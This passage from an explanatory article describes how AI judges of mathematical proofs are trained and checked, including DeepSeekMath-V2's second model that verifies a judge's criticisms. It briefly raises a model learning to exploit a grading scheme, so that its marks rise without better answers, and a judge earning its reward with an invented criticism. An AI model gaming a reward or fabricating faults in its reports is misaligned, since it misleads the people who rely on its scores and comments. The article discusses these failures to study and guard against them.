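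This shows that a scheme closes one loophole, but a model might still learn to exploit the scheme itself. To test for that, researchers would need experts to grade samples throughout training. If the judge's marks kept rising while the experts' grades did not, the model would be learning to get higher marks without giving better answers.

Including a test that the judge doesn't mark partly guards against bias in the judge's marks. In the hint-splicing study, Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to select the training solutions and was also one of the three judges, so higher proof marks might partly reflect Gemini's preferences. But the trained model's accuracy on short-answer contest questions, which a program checked, also rose from 60.6% to 64.4%.

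### Checking the judge's criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained a judge for proofs without giving it reference solutions or problem-specific marking schemes. The judge lists the faults in a proof, then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first, the judge's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's.

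That reward has its own loophole, because a judge can earn it in full with an invented criticism. It could give Ana 0 because she "squared the equation incorrectly", when in fact she squared it correctly and made her real mistake later. The score would be right, but anyone who used the judge's comments to improve the proof would fix the wrong line.

DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the faults in the judge's report exist and whether they justify the score. If s is the expert's score, ŝ the judge's and m the second model's rating of the report from 0 to 1, the new reward for a properly formatted report is

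(1 − |ŝ − s|) × m.

The false report about Ana would now earn little or nothing. The average rating of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied those ratings, so they are not an independent measure of quality. That model also checks only the criticisms the judge makes, so it can't reveal an error the judge overlooked.

To reduce that risk, DeepSeek had the judge examine each new proof many times. If the second model confirmed faults in enough of the reports, the proof received the lower score. If no run produced a confirmed fault, the proof counted as correct. In the last rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human ones. The judge looks for faults without a list of known errors to guide it, so nobody has to predict what students will get wrong, but the method still fails if every run misses the same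 error.

MathArena has since used DeepSeek's procedure with a later DeepSeek model on the 2025 Putnam and submitted the proofs to the organisers, whose graders knew that an AI had written them but not which one. The system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants, so graders who had no part in producing the proofs also rated them highly. MathArena didn't enter a version without the second model, so the result doesn't show how much checking the criticisms contributed.
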